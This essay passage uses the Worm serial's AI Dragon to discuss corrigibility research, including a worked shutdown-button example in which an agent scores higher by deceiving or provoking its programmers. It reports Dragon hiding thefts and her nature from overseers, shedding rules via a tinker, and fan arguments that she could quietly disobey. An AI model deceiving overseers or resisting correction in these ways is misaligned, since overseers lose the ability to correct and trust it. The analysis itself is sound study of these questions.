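She does worse on honesty, and Richter's rules are not to blame. Saint stole three of her suits and she reported only one, so the PRT didn't know how much of her technology mercenaries had. She also hid from the PRT that she was an AI, presumably because she feared what people would do if they found out. But this condition is supposed to exclude an AI that deceives its overseers whenever the truth might hurt it. Soares and colleagues wrote about deceiving programmers, and there is no sign that she ever lied to Richter, but that seems like a technicality, because the PRT paid for her work and was the closest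 thing to an overseer she had left. Worm Wiki's list of Richter's restrictions includes nothing about honesty, which is odd because he planned to relax the rules once he was sure of her intentions.

Dragon could not meet the condition about broken safety measures, because Richter had made her unable to perceive the one that mattered most for controlling her. She clearly saw the point of such measures, since her armbands send out an alert whenever a hero wearing one is hurt.

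Dragon at first meets the condition of passing corrigibility on only trivially, because she isn't allowed to create any minds. Later she makes simple AIs to fly her craft, and by *Ward* she has more capable ones. It's unclear whether anyone but her and Defiant could switch them off. The condition also applies to her trigger event, which changes her in a way Richter had not planned for. Iron Maiden still works on her years afterwards, so people can still shut her down, but she has done nothing to preserve that ability.

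### Being unable to resist and not wanting to

By this standard Dragon isn't corrigible, although she is under tighter control than almost any other character in the serial. Soares and colleagues advise against designs like hers, writing that it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". If programmers add a penalty for deception to an agent that would still gain by deceiving them, the agent has a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

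Richter's ban on asking for changes didn't stop Dragon from growing close to a tinker who might offer to make them, and through him she got rid of several of the rules. It would be unfair to call this manipulation, since she loves him.

Still, Dragon differs from the agent that worried Soares and colleagues, which has the wrong goals and protects them from correction. She mostly wants what Richter wanted her to want. She is willing to risk herself for people and resents only being forced to do so. But she does object to the limits on her growth and to obeying a ruler she thinks is wrong. Richter died before he found out which of his rules held her back from things she wanted and which demanded what she would have done anyway.

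Soares and colleagues tried, on a very small scale, to build a mind with no wish to resist. Their agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It scores points for its normal work if they don't press the button, and for shutting down if they do.

Suppose, for illustration, that normal work is worth 100 points, shutting down is worth 20, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. If the agent behaves honestly, it can expect 60 points. If it deceives the programmers, the effort lowers the value of its normal work to 95 points, but the chance of a press falls to 10%. Its expected score rises to 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5, so it deceives them.

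A bigger reward for shutting down creates the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 200 points, an honest agent expects 150. But if it gives up the same 5 points to frighten its programmers into pressing the button 90% of the time, it expects 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 200 = 189.5, so it might do something harmful on purpose to get itself switched off. If shutting down is worth exactly 100, honesty scores 100, deception 95.5 and provocation 99.5, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

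An agent balanced like this is indifferent to the button, which unfortunately means it has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Richter got a similar result by a cruder method when he gave Dragon her blind spot. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements, and they described even this simple problem as wide open.

### Should Dragon have refused to jail Canary?

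Much of what readers have written about *Worm* is in the comments under each chapter, which TV Tropes describes as jumbled and unindexed, so we can't tell from a few arguments what readers in general think of Dragon.

Posters in *Wormverse ideas, recs, and fic discussion thread 1* disagree about whether Dragon had to jail Canary. One of them argues that authority has limits. A dog catcher can order Dragon to hand over a stray, but he can't order her to take a leashed dog away from a child, let alone detain the child. By the same reasoning, she wouldn't have to obey a president who told her to kill his opponent. The highest authority in the United States is the Constitution, so Dragon could read it, decide that Canary had been denied due process and refuse to imprison her. Or she could disobey quietly and make Canary disappear on the way to the Birdcage.

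Another poster answers that interlude 10.5 rules this out. Dragon believes that a villain who can control minds could have himself declared ruler and then give her vile orders. Nobody comes to power legally by mind control, so her code must respond to authority alone and treat laws as just more orders. The poster adds that Dragon thinks this is stupid too.

The reply is that her code must contain some test of who counts as an authority, or any villain could declare himself emperor and control her. In the American Civil War, for example, that test would have determined whether she had to arrest Jefferson Davis for Abraham Lincoln or stop freeing slaves because Davis told her to.

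The despot passage in the interlude supports the stricter reading. The proposal to let Dragon judge the law for herself would still have been better for Canary, but it would make Dragon harder to correct. If she misread the Constitution and a court told her so, she would have to decide whether the court's ruling was lawful. Corrigibility has the same problem, because an AI that accepts only the corrections it agrees with is hard to correct when it is mistaken. If it accepts corrections from everybody instead, whoever reaches it first can use it for their own ends.

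A third poster wonders why Saint didn't speak up for Canary and win some good publicity. It's a fair question for anyone who thinks Saint was simply being prudent. Canary's case was a real example of an AI helping to carry out an unjust sentence, and he could have used it to warn people about Dragon without killing anyone.

### Fan fiction as argument

Fans also argue by rewriting the story. In BatRou-Dawg's *Forging a Waifu Harem* (2022), a crossover with the science-fiction setting Warhammer 40,000, Richter's own restrictions stop Dragon from saving him. As Newfoundland sinks, a wooden beam in his apartment bursts and a splinter cuts his neck. He had once ordered Dragon not to touch him unless he asked. The splinter has probably destroyed his voice, so he can't take the order back, and she watches him die in about eleven seconds. Without the cap on her speed, she could have warned him 2.8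 seconds before the beam broke, and she counts 351 ways he might have lived.

The story makes a better argument that Richter wronged Dragon than its title suggests. Richter can correct any bad order by speaking, but he gave no thought to an emergency in which he couldn't speak. In this version he did plan a little for his death, so dying cancels 83 of his minor orders but leaves the main ones in place. However, the author decided where the splinter went. In a different accident, the ban on touching might have protected Richter from a faulty mechanical arm. And in *Worm*, Dragon must put human lives before her own, though nobody knows whether that would have overridden a direct order from him.

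The crossover's narrator is equally angry with Defiant, whose edits he calls mutilation. He accuses Defiant of making Dragon give up "four-fifths of her mind", which is an exaggeration, and ignores that she agreed to the edits. He lacks the living tissue to repair her, so he orders his machines to find the nearest human and doesn't care whom he has to butcher, which would horrify Dragon.

The title of *jailbreaking dragon*, a 1,115-post glowfic (collaborative fiction written post by post), also treats restrictions as something to escape. People jailbreak a phone to remove the manufacturer's limits, but jailbreaking a chatbot usually means tricking it into helping when it should refuse. Both meanings fit what happens to Dragon, since Defiant removes limits to help her and Teacher alters her for his own purposes.

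In another glowfic version of *Worm*'s world, Dragon and the Guild have promoted a treaty that grants citizenship to any AI that passes a formal version of the Turing test. The AI becomes a citizen of the country where it takes the test, provided that country has signed. Examiners interview the AI and draw up a psychological profile, then find five human volunteers with similar profiles. A judge who has never met any of them talks to all six by text for four hours, in private chats and as a group. The examiners delay everyone's replies to match the slowest volunteer, so the judge can't identify the AI by its speed. Every half hour the judge estimates how likely each participant is to be the AI. The AI fails if the judge identifies it too often or too confidently.

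Dragon would probably pass the test, since she has convinced almost everyone for years that she is human. But the test measures how human an AI seems, which doesn't show whether it is safe. An AI that intended harm could pass as easily, and a harmless one might fail because it talks unusually. If Dragon passed, she would have a good claim to be free of Richter's rules, but the examiners would still know very little about what she would do without them.

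The legal scholar Peter Salib makes a case for AI rights that doesn't depend on the AI resembling a human. In AXRP's *44* (2025), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, he proposes letting sufficiently capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who interfere with them unreasonably. He assumes that these AIs have goals that don't quite match ours, and he thinks that how they treat us will depend partly on how we treat them, because an AI that can earn and keep something has more to lose from a fight.

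Dragon already sells technology to the PRT, but hardly as an equal, because she has to obey the authorities she sells to. If the law recognized her, she could at least have reported all three thefts and sued Saint openly. Such rights wouldn't have protected her from Iron Maiden, though, since Saint was willing to break the law. They would also have given her more ways to resist correction, and Salib's proposal makes most sense for people who doubt they can build a reliably corrigible AI.

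Other people distrust arguments from fiction altogether. In *noosphere89's shortform*, a series of short LessWrong posts, noosphere89 complained that many assumptions about AI doom "probably come from fanfiction stories, not reality". Another user replied that this was clearly false. noosphere89 then offered to weaken the claim, and said that many people had come to the site through stories such as HPMOR and had nothing like the structure of a science to steer them away from unpromising ideas.

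The complaint in that exchange also applies to Dragon, though the exchange wasn't about her. She stays kind after Defiant frees her because Wildbow wrote her that way. Saint should have taken her two years of good behavior seriously, since they really happened in his world, but we can't infer from them how a real AI would behave. We couldn't have inferred it if Wildbow had made her murder everyone, either. But anyone can check the problems with her rules without trusting the author. If only one man may authorize changes and he dies, nobody can authorize them, regardless of the AI's character.

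### Dragon and today's AI systems

In one parody in *Worm Crack One-Shots*, Richter is so isolated and lonely that he has no idea how to give Dragon a social manner. He cobbles together "some kind of 'large language model'" that answers prompts with the most relevant words according to her training data, with unintended consequences. The joke depends on how different this is from the original Dragon's programming. Wildbow's Richter writes rules that Dragon cannot break, whereas developers mostly train language models on examples and feedback until they tend to behave as intended, and no identifiable line of code tells the models to obey the law.

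Today's systems have nearly the opposite problem from Dragon's. Her rules hold even when breaking them would leave everyone involved better off, while a model's trained habits can fail in a new situation or with a persistent user. Developers can also retrain a model or go back to an earlier version, and neither depends on one particular person staying alive.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight by lying, sabotage or escape. It goes further than Richter did by explaining why, in the hope that Claude will agree, but it requires less obedience. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it considers wrong. A warden who followed this document could have refused to lock Canary up, but could not have tricked the court or smuggled her out. If someone steals the model, Claude is supposed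 to stop helping and become passive, without fighting back. Dragon could not stop helping a despot, and Teacher's code left her free to do almost anything except oppose him.

A document like this can only shape what a model tends to do, and some researchers want firmer guarantees. One formal approach to corrigibility separates the reward for accepting oversight from the reward for doing a task well and always ranks oversight first, so that no amount of good work can make up for resisting a shutdown. This is closer to Richter's approach, though it works on what the agent prefers and not only on what it can do. However, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will stay safe after someone has tampered with it, although it is possible to check over a limited number of steps. Defiant faced this problem after every edit, because watching Dragon for a week couldn't establish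 that she would stay safe afterward.

Learning makes all of this harder. Some people who work on alignment argue that a very capable mind has to keep learning, and that enough learning will change even the parts its designers thought were fixed. They also argue that the mind's goals put pressure on everything else in it, so a constraint will survive after it is installed only if something in the mind maintains it. Critics find the argument too vague to assess, or doubt that a capable mind would bother to rebuild itself so thoroughly. Another objection is that a mind can revise all its beliefs while its method of revising them stays the same. The reply is that the method designers write down may soon stop being the one the mind actually uses.

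Dragon's code lasted for years and survived even her trigger event, but she wasn't allowed to change it, and she wanted much of it gone. Once Defiant could change it, the first major rule he removed was the obedience rule. She remained willing to risk herself for people after that, presumably because she had never wanted to lose that willingness.

A rule's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. Dragon must put human lives before her own, and she is sure that she isn't human. If learning more about people had convinced her that she was, the rule could have begun to protect her as well.
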